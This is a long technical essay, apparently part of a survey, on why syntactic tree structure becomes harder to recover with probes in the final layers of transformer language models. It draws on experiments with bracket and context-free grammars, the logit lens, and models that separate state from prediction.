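Even if Yang and colleagues turn out to be right about the direction, the last layer can be more tree-like overall while the grammatical tree is harder to read. A structural probe works with roughly 64 to 128 dimensions out of several thousand. Let P be the projection onto those dimensions and Q the projection onto all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖P(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² + ‖Q(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²

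The probe measures only the first part, while distances between raw vectors give the total. If the first part matched the tree exactly at a middle layer, with values from 1 to 5, and the second part varied irregularly between 0 and 50 because of word meaning, topic and position, the probe would score perfectly but the raw distances would hardly reflect the tree. Some evidence suggests that syntax is a minor part of the total. Acevedo and colleagues found that in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, the syntax centroid and a similar average for meaning together account for at most about 40% of a sentence vector's squared length.

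Suppose that at the last layer the first part has become noisy, while the second is close to 50 for every pair of words. The probe would do worse, but the raw distances would fit a tree better than before. If all points are equally far apart, the three sums in the four-point condition are equal and δ is 0. The fitting tree is a star, with each word at the end of its own branch and no word at the centre. This tree is the same for every sentence.

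Vectors chosen at random come close to such a star. In 4,096 dimensions, their distances are so nearly equal that the normalised δ averages about 0.005. An exact encoding of the example sentence's syntax tree, built with Coenen and colleagues' construction, scores as slightly less tree-like, with an average of about 0.02 over all 35 sets of four words. This is because its squared distances match the tree, whereas the four-point test in the atlas uses plain distances.

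The two measurements on raw vectors can also disagree with each other. A spanning tree exists for any set of points, and StructLens builds one using only the shortest distance from each token to an earlier one, whereas the four-point condition also depends on long distances. If the seven words of the example were placed in order on seven corners of a regular octagon, each word's nearest predecessor would be the word just before it, so StructLens would draw a chain and give the highest possible share of consecutive groups. But the first, third, fifth and seventh words would form a square, which violates the four-point condition as badly as any four points can. A layer could therefore have both the strongest local groups and the least tree-like shape.

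## How much of the tree next-word prediction requires

The decline in readable syntax towards the output would be expected if predicting the next word required only a small part of the tree. Partway through a sentence, a model could hold the full tree of the words so far. It could instead hold only the predictive state, which is the minimum information about those words needed to predict all later words as well as possible. Or it could hold only the probabilities of the next word, which don't determine what follows it. A small artificial language lets us distinguish these three possibilities exactly.

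### Counting open brackets

The language consists of nested brackets. A single symbol, S, generates all of it by two rules:

S → ( S ) S, with probability 0.4

S → nothing, with probability 0.6

The grammar produces a string by starting with S and applying the rules until no S remains. Applying the first rule once and then replacing both new S's with nothing gives "()". This is a probabilistic context-free grammar because the rules for S and their probabilities are the same wherever S appears. Such grammars produce phrase-structure trees, not dependency trees.

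At every point in a string, the next item to expand is an S. With probability 0.4 it opens a new bracket. Otherwise it produces nothing, and the next symbol is a closing bracket if any bracket is still open, or the end of the string if none is.

| String so far | Open brackets | Next symbol | If that symbol is ")", the one after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | "(" 0.4, ")" 0.6 | "(" 0.4, end 0.6 |
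| (() | 1 | "(" 0.4, ")" 0.6 | "(" 0.4, end 0.6 |
| (( | 2 | "(" 0.4, ")" 0.6 | "(" 0.4, ")" 0.6 |

The trees for "(" and "(()" differ, because the second contains a finished pair. But each has one open bracket, and every continuation is equally likely after either. After "((" the odds for the next symbol are still the same, but the string can no longer end one symbol later. In general, two beginnings u and v have the same predictive state if

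P(w | u) = P(w | v)

for every possible continuation w. In this language the predictive state is the number of open brackets, while the next-symbol odds depend only on whether that number is zero.

The differences grow with length. There are 252 possible beginnings of ten symbols, each with its own tree. They fall into six predictive states, one for each possible number of open brackets (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10), and have only two sets of next-symbol odds. Identifying the tree takes up to 8 bits, the state at most 2.6, and the odds at most 1.

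A recurrent network passes a running summary from each word to the next, and the predictive state has to fit into that summary. A left-to-right transformer doesn't have this constraint, because later positions can attend to all the earlier ones. Its last layer has to hold the least, because only the output matrix uses the vectors there, and they only need to yield the next-word probabilities. Later predictions can get the information they need from the layers below. The tree may therefore disappear from the last layer without making prediction worse, though it doesn't have to.

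### Choosing a verb

"The keys to the cabinet" is the English counterpart of "(()". "Keys" still needs a plural verb, while "the cabinet" belongs to a finished phrase, like the inner pair of brackets. "The keys" corresponds to "(". It is three words shorter and has a smaller tree, but it also has one plural subject without a verb, so both beginnings can be followed by "are" but not "is". "The keys that the guards" corresponds to "((". The next verb is again plural, perhaps "carry", but "keys" then still needs a verb of its own.

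Real agreement requires more than counting, because the verb has to match a particular noun. Bracket languages can imitate this by using several types of bracket, each closed only by its own partner. The type of the next closing bracket then depends only on the most recent bracket still open, while the predictive state is the ordered list of all open brackets.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on such strings, with 20 to 40 types of bracket. Probes could read the number of open brackets and the tree distances from the vectors. In the harder versions of the task, removing the directions that encode the number of open brackets did not lower accuracy on widely separated pairs. Blocking attention to the latest open bracket lowered that accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention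 to a random position lowered it by about one point.

The count may still help the model find the right bracket. The 2021 paper *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* describes a possible network in which the first layer counts the depth at each position and the second uses that depth to attend to the latest open bracket. Sharma and colleagues found that depth and distance help direct attention in their trained models.

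A repeat of the test used template sentences in which up to three prepositional phrases separated the subject from its verb. The model chose the right verb form at least 99% of the time. In three of four training runs, blocking the verb's attention to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. These models have one attention head per layer, and each task depends on a single earlier word, so the result is weak evidence about predictions that combine several parts of a sentence.

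### Parsing and predicting with the same table

Brackets show where each phrase begins and ends. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used grammars that don't. Their strings run to as many as 729 symbols, in the main grammars drawn from an alphabet of just three, and the same few neighbouring symbols can belong to different phrases. The usual way to parse such a string is dynamic programming, which solves short stretches first, stores the answers and combines them. Let D(i, j, a) be true if symbols i + 1 to j can form a phrase of type a. If the grammar has the rule a → b c, then

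D(k, i, b) and D(i, j, c) together imply D(k, j, a)

Prediction takes a second table. Let F(j, a) be true if something of type a can come directly after the first j symbols. If the grammar has the rule b → c a, then

F(i, b) and D(i, j, c) together imply F(j, a)

For example, a sentence can consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. "The keys to the cabinet" is a noun phrase that can start a sentence, so a verb phrase can come next.

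The predictive state includes the entries of F at earlier positions as well as the current one. In the bracket language, the current entries are the same after "(" and "((", but the earlier entries differ. The procedure looks up these earlier entries when a bracket closes. In a transformer, attention could perform this lookup.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on these strings, then used a linear probe on the last layer to predict the types of the phrases containing each symbol. On the hardest grammar, the probe's accuracy was 100% for the smallest phrases and 85.9% for the largest ones tested, compared with 71.3% and 68.6% when the network had random weights. On the easier grammars, the probe was almost always right. The vectors at a phrase's last symbol and its immediate neighbours were enough to identify the phrase's type.

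So the last layer of a trained left-to-right model can contain much of the tree. But the end of a phrase is also where its type matters most for what follows, as the rule for F shows, so the result doesn't establish that the last layer keeps parts of the tree that are no longer needed for prediction.

The evidence that these models carry out dynamic programming is weaker. After subtracting the average attention at each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that positions at the ends of phrases attend most to the nearest earlier phrase ends, the positions the procedure would need to read from. However, they also trained a variant in which each head averages over a fixed number of preceding symbols, so its attention can't single out phrase ends. On the hardest grammar, this variant came closer to the true next-symbol probabilities than the standard GPT-2 (an average divergence of 0.0011 against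 0.0046), and its last layer encoded the large phrases better. Attention to phrase ends is evidently not the only way to get the tree into the vectors.

The training task also matters. DeBERTa, a masked model, reached 77.5% for the largest phrases, compared with 93.5% for a GPT-2 variant that also used relative positions. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a masked symbol can be guessed from its twenty or so neighbours, without the larger structure.

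### From local patterns to a summary

In *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on strings from probabilistic context-free grammars to study how this information develops across layers. The models closely matched the true next-symbol probabilities, and probes recovered information that classical parsers use. Early layers accumulate local patterns, and later layers combine them into a compact summary for predicting the next symbol. This summary seems more like a predictive state, or part of one, than a complete tree.

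They also designed a transformer by hand that parses grammars with two-way branching. Its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the string's length, much as a balanced binary tree over 1,024 words has only ten levels. The design proves that such a parser is possible. The trained models resemble it in their predictions and internal representations, which is evidence that they learn something similar.

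In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, Parley points out that all the trees in these experiments had the same shape. A model could tell from a symbol's position which phrase it belonged to, and only had to work out the phrase's type. The same limitation applies to *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun et al., 2025), which found that successive layers of trained models reconstruct the hierarchy at longer and longer ranges.

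Parley let the tree's shape vary, with two or three branches at every node, so three levels of branching allow 1,872 shapes. The best possible predictor for such strings is the inside-outside algorithm. Its inside pass works up from the words and computes how likely each stretch of words is under each phrase type. Its outside pass works back down and uses the rest of the string to rule out phrases that fit locally but not overall.

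Trained models with six and twelve layers built the tree by the middle layers and refined the prediction in the second half, although the type of the largest phrase could still be read from the final layer. When all trees had the same shape, a three-layer model showed no such division, and each layer improved the prediction to the best possible with one more level of grammar. The division therefore seems to arise because the model has to work out the tree's shape.

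The training behind this apparent counterexample to the decline was unusual. Ordinary language models are trained to predict a word at every position, but here only the prediction of each string's last word counted. The probes read phrase types from earlier positions, where the model did not have to predict anything, so training did not push the upper layers to replace the tree with anything else.

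Parley's grammars also let us calculate how much each level of the tree narrows the prediction. With eight symbols and the rule density used in training, his counting formula gives an average of about 2.7 candidates for the last word of a fully three-way tree if one uses only the lowest level of rules. Adding the second level cuts this to 1.6, and adding the third, the top of the tree, cuts it only to 1.3.

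### Guessing masked words

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that the inside-outside algorithm is also optimal for predicting masked words when the text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Parsing is therefore sufficient for optimal prediction on such text, but the theorem doesn't show that it is necessary, since any other computation that gives the same probabilities does equally well.

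They also proved that a transformer can run the algorithm, but their exact design is enormous. For 25-word sentences and a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, it needs about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads in each and 80,000 dimensions, far beyond the size of BERT-base. To shrink the design, they restricted the algorithm to the most frequent types of phrase and measured the effect on parsing and prediction:

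| Phrase types kept | Parsing score (F1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 40 | 75.4 | 54.1 |
| 20 | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| 10 | 60.3 | 59.6 |

The parsing score, F1, combines the share of true phrases found with the share of proposed phrases that are correct. Perplexity expresses the difficulty of predicting the next word as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. With ten phrase types, F1 drops by 18 points while perplexity rises by 17%, so a rough parse still supports fairly good predictions. The smallest design that Zhao and colleagues recommend uses only 15 attention heads per layer, but it still has two layers for every word in the longest sentence.

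To get evidence about learning, they trained RoBERTa models on text generated from the same grammar. This text has English syntax but no coherent meaning that a probe could use.

| Layers in the trained model | Perplexity on new text | Best parsing score of a linear probe (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.6 | 63.2 |
| 3 | 105.8 | 70.0 |
| 6 | 104.6 | 71.2 |
| 12 | 106.7 | 71.3 |

The models learn approximate parses, since a probe on vectors without context scores below 41. But a three-layer model predicts as well as a twelve-layer one, and it can't be following a design that needs two layers per word. Even a one-layer model comes within 6% of the best perplexity. On text with the grammar of English, quite shallow processing apparently provides most of what helps to predict a missing word.

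The twelve-layer model also contains approximations to what the algorithm computes. A small neural probe used the model's last layer to estimate how likely each stretch of words was to be a phrase. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.93 for two-word stretches and 0.77 for ten-word ones.

The tree structure that probes could recover hardly declined in this model. A linear probe that predicted relative depth in the tree peaked at 80.3% and still scored 79.9% at the last layer, losing about 2% of its lead over its score on vectors without context. A small neural probe lost about 20% of its lead, mostly at the last layer, though its scores also fluctuated between earlier layers.

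### Dropping finished phrases

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* that a left-to-right transformer could predict the next word without the full tree. Their proof covers grammars with a fixed number of levels, d, in which all the rules for a given symbol have the same length. The network they construct by hand has d ordinary layers followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers.

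The ordinary layers work upwards and replace each finished phrase with a single symbol for its type. In one of the paper's examples, they reduce the first seven words to three symbols, which stand for a large finished phrase, a smaller one and a single word. The feed-forward layers then work down from the top level, narrowing the options at each step until only two of the language's ten words can come next. This second stage does not use the internal structure of the finished phrases.

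The proof does not imply that training would produce such a network. The network's task is also easier than language modelling, because it only has to avoid words that can't come next. It could give all the permitted words equal probability and still meet the definition. The design needs one attention head per layer for every possible tree shape, and Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their size bounds loose for real corpora such as the Penn Treebank.

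According to *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't recognise all regular languages, a simpler class than the context-free ones, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. Any given model would therefore be unable to recognise some grammars when strings can be of unlimited length. English sentences are short and rarely nest deeply, so this limit may seldom matter in practice.

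### Ambiguity and meaning in English

An English sentence can have more than one tree. In "I saw him with the binoculars", an example that Parley uses, either person may have the binoculars. The probability of the next word w after the words u is then an average over the possible trees T:

P(w | u) = Σ P(T | u) P(w | T, u)

If both trees make a full stop equally likely, predicting it doesn't require a choice between them. The difference may become useful a sentence later, for predicting who lowered the binoculars. The predictive state therefore has to preserve both readings and their probabilities, which a single tree can't do. Parley's training grammars hardly test this, because almost every complete string in them has only one possible tree, even when its parts are ambiguous.

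Meaning causes a larger problem. In a context-free grammar, a finished phrase affects the rest of the string only through its type. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the city" have the same structure, but "are in the drawer" is more likely to follow the first. A model of English can't reduce either phrase to "plural noun phrase" without predicting worse. The predictive state in the bracket language is a summary of the tree, but in English it also includes facts about the words, the topic and the situation that the tree alone doesn't contain. A model may therefore need less of the tree and far more of this other information.

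The artificial grammars are also harder than English, which is partly why Allen-Zhu and Li chose theirs. English sentences generated from a Penn Treebank grammar average only 28 tokens, neighbouring words often reveal the phrase they belong to, and a GPT-2 with about 100,000 parameters can learn the grammar to good accuracy. A network trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest strings therefore gains far more from building a deep and exact tree than one trained on English text.

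Models trained on text generated from a probabilistic grammar reproduce some behaviour of real language models. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) found that this training captured three known mechanisms better than training on purely sequential text, and checked the findings against a real-world model. One of the mechanisms is a pair of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. None of the three is a form of parsing, so this only indirectly supports applying the tree results to English.

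The bracket example suggests a test for natural-language models, whose late layers also change in other ways. If syntax fades because predicting the next word no longer requires it, the parts that are no longer needed should fade first. After "the keys to the cabinet", the link between "the" and "cabinet" is no longer needed, but the verb still depends on "keys" being plural. The last layers should therefore lose that link before they lose the subject's number. A layer profile that averages over all links can't show whether this happens.

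## How the final layers turn word vectors into predictions

No attention heads follow the last layer of a transformer, so only the output matrix uses that layer's vectors. It works on one position at a time:

s = W N(xᵢ(L))

Here xᵢ(L) is the vector for word i at the last layer L, N is the final normalisation, W is the output matrix, and s contains the token scores. The formula uses no other position's vector, so whether "cats" and "chase" are the right distance apart at the last layer has no effect on any prediction. Training therefore doesn't directly favour keeping tree distances in the last layer, which might be why structural probes do worse there.

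### Two uses of one vector

Training lowers the average prediction loss over all positions. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, which is the negative log-probability of the word that comes next. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient for the vector of word i at layer k is

∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ(k) + Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂xᵢ(k)

with the sum running over all later positions j. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, divide the training gradient in this way into a prediction term and a state term. At "cats", the prediction term rewards whatever helps to predict "in". The state term rewards whatever helps further on, such as the plural number that the model needs in order to choose "chase" over "chases".

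The state term is zero at the last layer of any standard left-to-right model. Attention in layer L uses vectors from layer L − 1, so no later prediction depends on xᵢ(L).

The argument from the output matrix holds exactly only for the last layer. A vector at layer L − 1 can still help later predictions through one round of attention, and a vector at layer L − 2 through two. In Llama-2-7B, the tree is easiest to read at layer 16 of 32, with 16 rounds of attention remaining. The argument can explain why the last layer drops the tree, but something else must also contribute to a decline that starts halfway through the model.

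A syntactic tree could also stay in the residual stream after the model stops using it, since information isn't removed just because it is unused. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, found leftover information of this kind in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of numbers. The correct output was the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous inputs x at some positions, and the current input at the others. The model learned to compute sin(10x) for each input immediately and store it for later positions. The value was still readable at the last layer, where no later position could use it, and only the output matrix filtered it out.

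That model had 128 dimensions and a single number to output, so it had more dimensions than its output needed. A language model has to set probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, yet much of its vector space still seems to matter little for the output. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026), changes in the most sensitive directions altered the prediction by orders of magnitude more than equally large changes in insensitive ones. This held at almost every layer, and the gap typically widened towards the output. A syntactic tree stored in the insensitive directions would therefore interfere little with the prediction.

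Irrelevant information left in a vector does shrink the part that determines the prediction, because the final normalisation brings every vector to about the same length. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, the useful part ends up at 71% of the length it would have without the leftover. A model can compensate by shrinking the leftover or enlarging the useful part.

Storing context and predicting the next word also appear to compete for the same vector. Monea and colleagues inserted a special token after every ordinary one and made the model predict from the special token. Later positions could attend to ordinary tokens at any distance, but to special tokens only within a window of 64. This lowered the prediction loss by 0.042 to 0.068 at five model sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Part of the gain came from the extra step of computation, since a variant that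 had the same step but used one vector for both purposes also beat the standard transformer. Its loss was about 0.02 higher than with full separation.

The competition may be mild, at least in small models. When Wu and colleagues trained language models without the state term, models the size of GPT-2 performed only slightly worse, because mostly the same features helped with the current word and later ones. The drop in performance was greater in bigger models, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia.

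### From the current word to the next

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) examined how the training objective affects what each layer contains. They trained three models with the same six-layer architecture on the same English text. One learned to predict the next word, one to fill in masked words, and one to encode sentences for translation into German. At each layer, they sorted five million word vectors into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster reveals about the word at that position.

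In the left-to-right model, information about the current word declined with depth while information about the next word grew. The translation encoder lost much less information about the current word. Its top vectors go to a decoder that can attend to all of them, rather than to an output matrix. In the masked model, information about the current word fell at first and recovered in the top two layers. Training selected 15% of the tokens for prediction, replaced a tenth of those with random words, and left another tenth unchanged. The model might therefore have to reproduce or correct any visible word.

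In left-to-right models, probes may do worse near the output partly because they can no longer identify which word a vector stands for. If BERT behaves like this smaller masked model, though, its words become easier to identify in the same layers where its syntactic trees become harder to recover, so the decline in BERT's probe results must have another cause.

Voita and colleagues also looked at syntax directly, using labels from combinatory categorial grammar. Each label lists what a word combines with on each side. The label for "chase" is (S\NP)/NP, meaning it needs a noun phrase on its right, here "the mice", and another on its left, here "The cats in cities", to form a sentence. They took many occurrences of 100 common words and checked how often those with the most similar vectors had the same label.

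In the left-to-right model, agreement on the left half of the label first rose and then fell, while information about the right half took shape. At "chase", the subject is already complete and the model has to predict "the", the first word of the object. The model therefore seems to build up information about the syntax of earlier words, then replace it with information about what comes next. This is close to what we would expect if finished parts of the tree faded first.

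This is the most direct evidence that next-word prediction displaces syntax, but it relies on which vectors are most similar, and that depends on their largest differences. Growing information about the next word can therefore change a vector's nearest neighbours even if a trained probe could still recover the left half of the label. The models were also small.

An earlier experiment with recurrent networks complicates the picture. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, trained a small classifier to decide whether two words share a dependency link, with 50% as the chance level:

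| What the network learned to do | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse sentences | 68% | 77% | 81% | 88% | 95% |
| Label who did what to whom | 58% | 69% | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| Translate | 61% | 73% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Predict words | 62% | 74% | 78% | 80% | 73% |

The parser's output depends on the tree, and its score rises through the top layer. The word predictor's score falls seven points at its last layer, which is consistent with the argument about the output matrix. But the translation encoder's score falls ten points after its first layer, even though it has no output matrix above it.

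Voita and colleagues cite this work as evidence that translation encoders keep improving up to the highest layer. This is true for labels of the larger phrases around a word, where accuracy on the highest phrases tested rises from 56% at layer 1 to 68% at layer 4, but not for dependency links. The four networks also differ in design and training data, so their curves are only roughly comparable.

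### Looking for the prediction in earlier layers

If the upper layers replace syntax with a prediction, one would like to know where the prediction appears. The logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output matrix to an earlier layer k as if it were the last one:

softmax(W N(xᵢ(k)))

A poor result doesn't mean that the layer contains no prediction. Later layers will still transform the vector, so layer k may encode the next word along directions that the output matrix doesn't read. A common remedy is to train a correction for each layer, which replaces x with

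(I + A)x + b

where I leaves the vector as it is, and the matrix A and the vector b are adjusted until the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained these corrections for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They then found the directions on which A acts most strongly at each layer and compared them between neighbouring layers. The similarity rises, stays high and falls, which gives three phases:

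| Phase | Average share of the layers | Final choice ranked first by the logit lens | Final choice ranked first after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | about 1% of the time | 20% rising to 35% |
| Middle | 59% | 3–10% | rising to about 56% |
| Late | 21% | 30–50% | higher still |

After correction, the model's final choice is often the leading candidate within the first few layers, so prediction begins well before the end. The late layers mainly convert the prediction into a form that the output matrix can decode. Their updates become up to ten times larger and concentrate on fewer directions. Most of what they add comes from the feed-forward steps.

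The timing only partly fits the syntax curve. The late phase begins almost four fifths of the way through the layers, while in most models probes recover trees best between half and two thirds of the way through. The rewriting could speed up the decline in syntax but probably doesn't start it. Lombardo and colleagues did not measure syntax, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

In their results, the late phase takes up about the same number of layers in shallow and deep models, while the middle phase grows with depth. This gives a way to test whether the late phase causes most of the fall in probe scores. If it does, the steep part of the fall should also span a similar number of layers in every model, rather than a similar share of the layers.

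### Separate vectors for memory and prediction

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, separated the two uses of a vector more completely than Monea and colleagues did, by giving each its own stack of layers. The state tower processes the text but never predicts a word. The prediction tower reads the state tower through attention and produces the next word. Positions in the prediction tower can't attend to one another, and the prediction tower sends no information back to the state tower. In the Sequential version, every prediction layer reads the top layer of the state tower.

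Kim trained these models and a standard 12-layer transformer on 20 billion tokens of web text, then used linear probes to predict the previous token from the vector at each position. A probe's loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so a loss of 2.16 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.16), or about 12%.

| Vectors | Probe loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
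|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, layer 10 | 2.16 | 12% |
| Standard transformer, layer 12 (last) | 3.98 | 1.9% |
| Sequential, top of the state tower | 2.03 | 13% |
| Sequential, top of the prediction tower | 4.45 | 1.2% |
| Guessing from the current token alone | 5.24 | 0.5% |

Within two layers, the standard transformer loses 59% of its advantage over a baseline that guesses from the current token. The state tower retains the information through its top layer, while the prediction tower loses it while forming the next-word probabilities.

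Kim also trained the model that Monea and colleagues designed. No part of this model uses the ordinary tokens' vectors at the last layer, and Kim found that disabling the layer for those tokens does not hurt performance. Yet the probe's loss there is 2.70, much lower than at the last layer of the standard transformer, although the two training runs differ by about 0.6. Information therefore seems to disappear because the model forms a prediction in the same vector, not merely because nothing uses it later.

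These results concern the identity of the previous word, which is a poor substitute for a tree. For example, "cities" comes just before "chase", but the two are not linked in the tree. The timing also differs. Kim's standard transformer loses information about the previous word only in its last two layers, while Vigneaux and colleagues found that trees in the smallest GPT-2, which also has 12 layers, are easiest to read earlier, at layer 8.

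### Models that do not predict words

If word prediction causes the decline, models with other training objectives should have different curves. Dumpala, Arps and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Syntax*, compared several 12-layer text encoders, using one probe for the links between words and another for the type of link that connects each word to its head. Two of the encoders, CLIP and FLAVA, learned to match captions with images:

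| Model | Training objective | UUAS at the embeddings | UUAS at layer 6 | UUAS at layer 12 | Link type at layer 6 | Link type at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Fill in masked words | 55.1% | 75.3% | 65.7% | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| MiniLM | Imitate the attention in BERT's last layer | 54.7% | 79.1% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 84.2% |
| FLAVA | Match images, fill in masked words | 53.1% | 71.6% | 59.9% | 85.8% | 83.0% |
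| CLIP | Match images | 53.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 71.8% | 59.3% |
| Sentence-MiniLM | MiniLM, retrained to compare sentences | 54.5% | 70.3% | 38.9% | 83.4% | 67.2% |

The clearest comparison is between MiniLM and its retrained version, Sentence-MiniLM. Retraining lowers UUAS by 9 points at layer 6 but by 34 points at layer 12. The same kind of retraining lowers UUAS at the last layer of RoBERTa-large from 60.7% to 35.4%. The training objective evidently has a strong effect on the last layers. But the steepest declines occur in models that learn to produce one vector for a whole sentence, not in models that predict words. Word prediction is therefore not the only objective that weakens tree structure in the last layers, and its effect is fairly mild.

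To find links, a probe has to compare the vectors of two words, but it can read a link's type from the dependent's vector alone. Between layers 6 and 12, RoBERTa-base loses 47% of its lead over the embeddings on links, but only 10% on types. In FLAVA, the figures are 63% and 14%. This fits the argument from the output matrix. The matrix can use a word's grammatical role, which helps determine which word belongs at that position, but it can't use the distance to another vector.

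Dumpala and colleagues also tested the probes on grammatical but meaningless sentences at multiple layers, whereas the first nonsense-word experiments had tested only each model's best layer. RoBERTa-base's score fell from 72.1% at layer 6 to 61.6% at layer 12, about the same drop as on ordinary text. The decline in this model therefore doesn't happen because clues about word meaning become harder to read.

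The decline doesn't require a model to reproduce words either. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) measured code length, the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, in BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. ELECTRA learns to decide whether another model has swapped each word, a yes-or-no question. It encodes linguistic information in deeper layers than the other two, but in all three the encoding gets worse towards the final layers. ELECTRA still makes a separate decision at every position, so its decline is compatible with the idea that information about pairs of words fades when the output doesn't need it.

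Further training on a new task can also change the upper layers. According to *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021), BERT keeps its linguistic information up to layer 9 after such training. Above that layer, training on tasks such as detecting paraphrases preserves the information, while training to judge whether a review is positive erodes it. However, the tasks that preserve it have only a few thousand training examples each, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for the others, so the models trained on the smaller datasets may simply have changed less.

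### Scale, direction and a deciding experiment

Probe scores could also fall because the upper layers change the scale or direction of the vectors. A change that is the same for every word can't be responsible. Suppose a layer turns each vector x into Mx + c, where M is an invertible matrix. A probe that used the matrix B before can now use BM⁻¹, and

‖BM⁻¹(Mxᵢ + c − Mxⱼ − c)‖² = ‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²

so all the distances stay the same. The misalignment that defeats the logit lens is therefore no obstacle in itself to a probe that researchers retrain at every layer.

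Changes that vary from word to word are harder to correct. If a layer doubles the vector for "cats" but leaves "chase" unchanged, and does the reverse in another sentence, no single matrix can restore the distances in both. Large updates in late layers can also make a probe less accurate if it is trained on only a few thousand sentences, because it has to find a small tree signal among much larger differences. Either problem would lower scores for links more than scores for link types, so the contrast in RoBERTa and FLAVA doesn't settle the question.

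Fayyaz and colleagues show that the scale of vectors can be misleading. XLNet's input vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers, so a probe that mixes all the layers gives the input a large weight to compensate. An earlier study had taken that weight as a sign that the input was especially informative. Using a separate probe for each layer avoids this error, but it doesn't remove the effects of uneven scale within a layer.

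Structural probes on Kim's models, whose weights are public, could separate these explanations. The three accounts make different predictions about the tree at the top layer:

| Vectors at the top layer | What uses them | If forming a prediction removes the tree | If the tree fades once attention no longer uses it | If depth alone makes it harder to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, state tower | The prediction tower | Stays readable | Stays readable | Declines |
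| Monea and colleagues' model, ordinary tokens | Nothing | Stays readable | Declines | Declines |
| Standard transformer | The output matrix | Declines | Declines | Declines |

Each probe should run twice, once on the raw vectors and once after rescaling every vector to the same length. If rescaling restored the tree at the last layer of the standard transformer, differences in length would be the main cause of the decline there. The models have at most a few hundred million parameters, so even a clear result would not explain why the decline in a model like Llama-2-7B begins halfway through the layers.

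## Whether late syntax is erased, recoded or only harder to read

A lower probe score near the output can mean three things. The vectors may no longer contain the tree (erasure). They may contain it in another format, for example along different directions (recoding). Or they may still contain it in much the same format, but alongside so much other information that a simple probe reads it less well.

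To distinguish these cases, researchers can train a stronger probe on the last layer, or apply a probe trained on a middle layer to the last one without retraining it. They can also edit the late vectors and check whether the model's output changes.

| What happened to the tree | Stronger probe trained on the last layer | Middle-layer probe applied to the last layer | Edit to the late vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
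| Erased | Fails too | Scores at chance | Has no effect |
| Recoded | Succeeds if it suits the new format | Fails or makes systematic errors | Works only along the new directions |
| Harder to read | Recovers much of what the simple probe misses | Works, but less well | Works along the old directions |

An edit can change the output only if the model still uses the information, so an edit that has no effect is compatible with all three rows.

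Recoding alone would not normally lower probe scores from one layer to the next, because a retrained linear probe can compensate for any invertible linear change that is the same for every word. Recoding lowers the score only if a linear probe can't read the new format well, and it is then difficult to tell apart from a tree that has merely become harder to read.

### What injectivity rules out

Strict erasure would mean that texts with different trees end up with the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, a left-to-right transformer gives any two different texts different vectors at the last token of the last layer. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, random starting weights and a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes below 1. The network's components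 must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU have.

The proof treats the distance between two vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r(s; θ) is the last vector for the text s. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that has no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which the two vectors differ, so h isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the vectors coincide, and gradient descent almost surely never moves the weights to a point where they do. It is still possible to build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two words the same entry in the embedding table.

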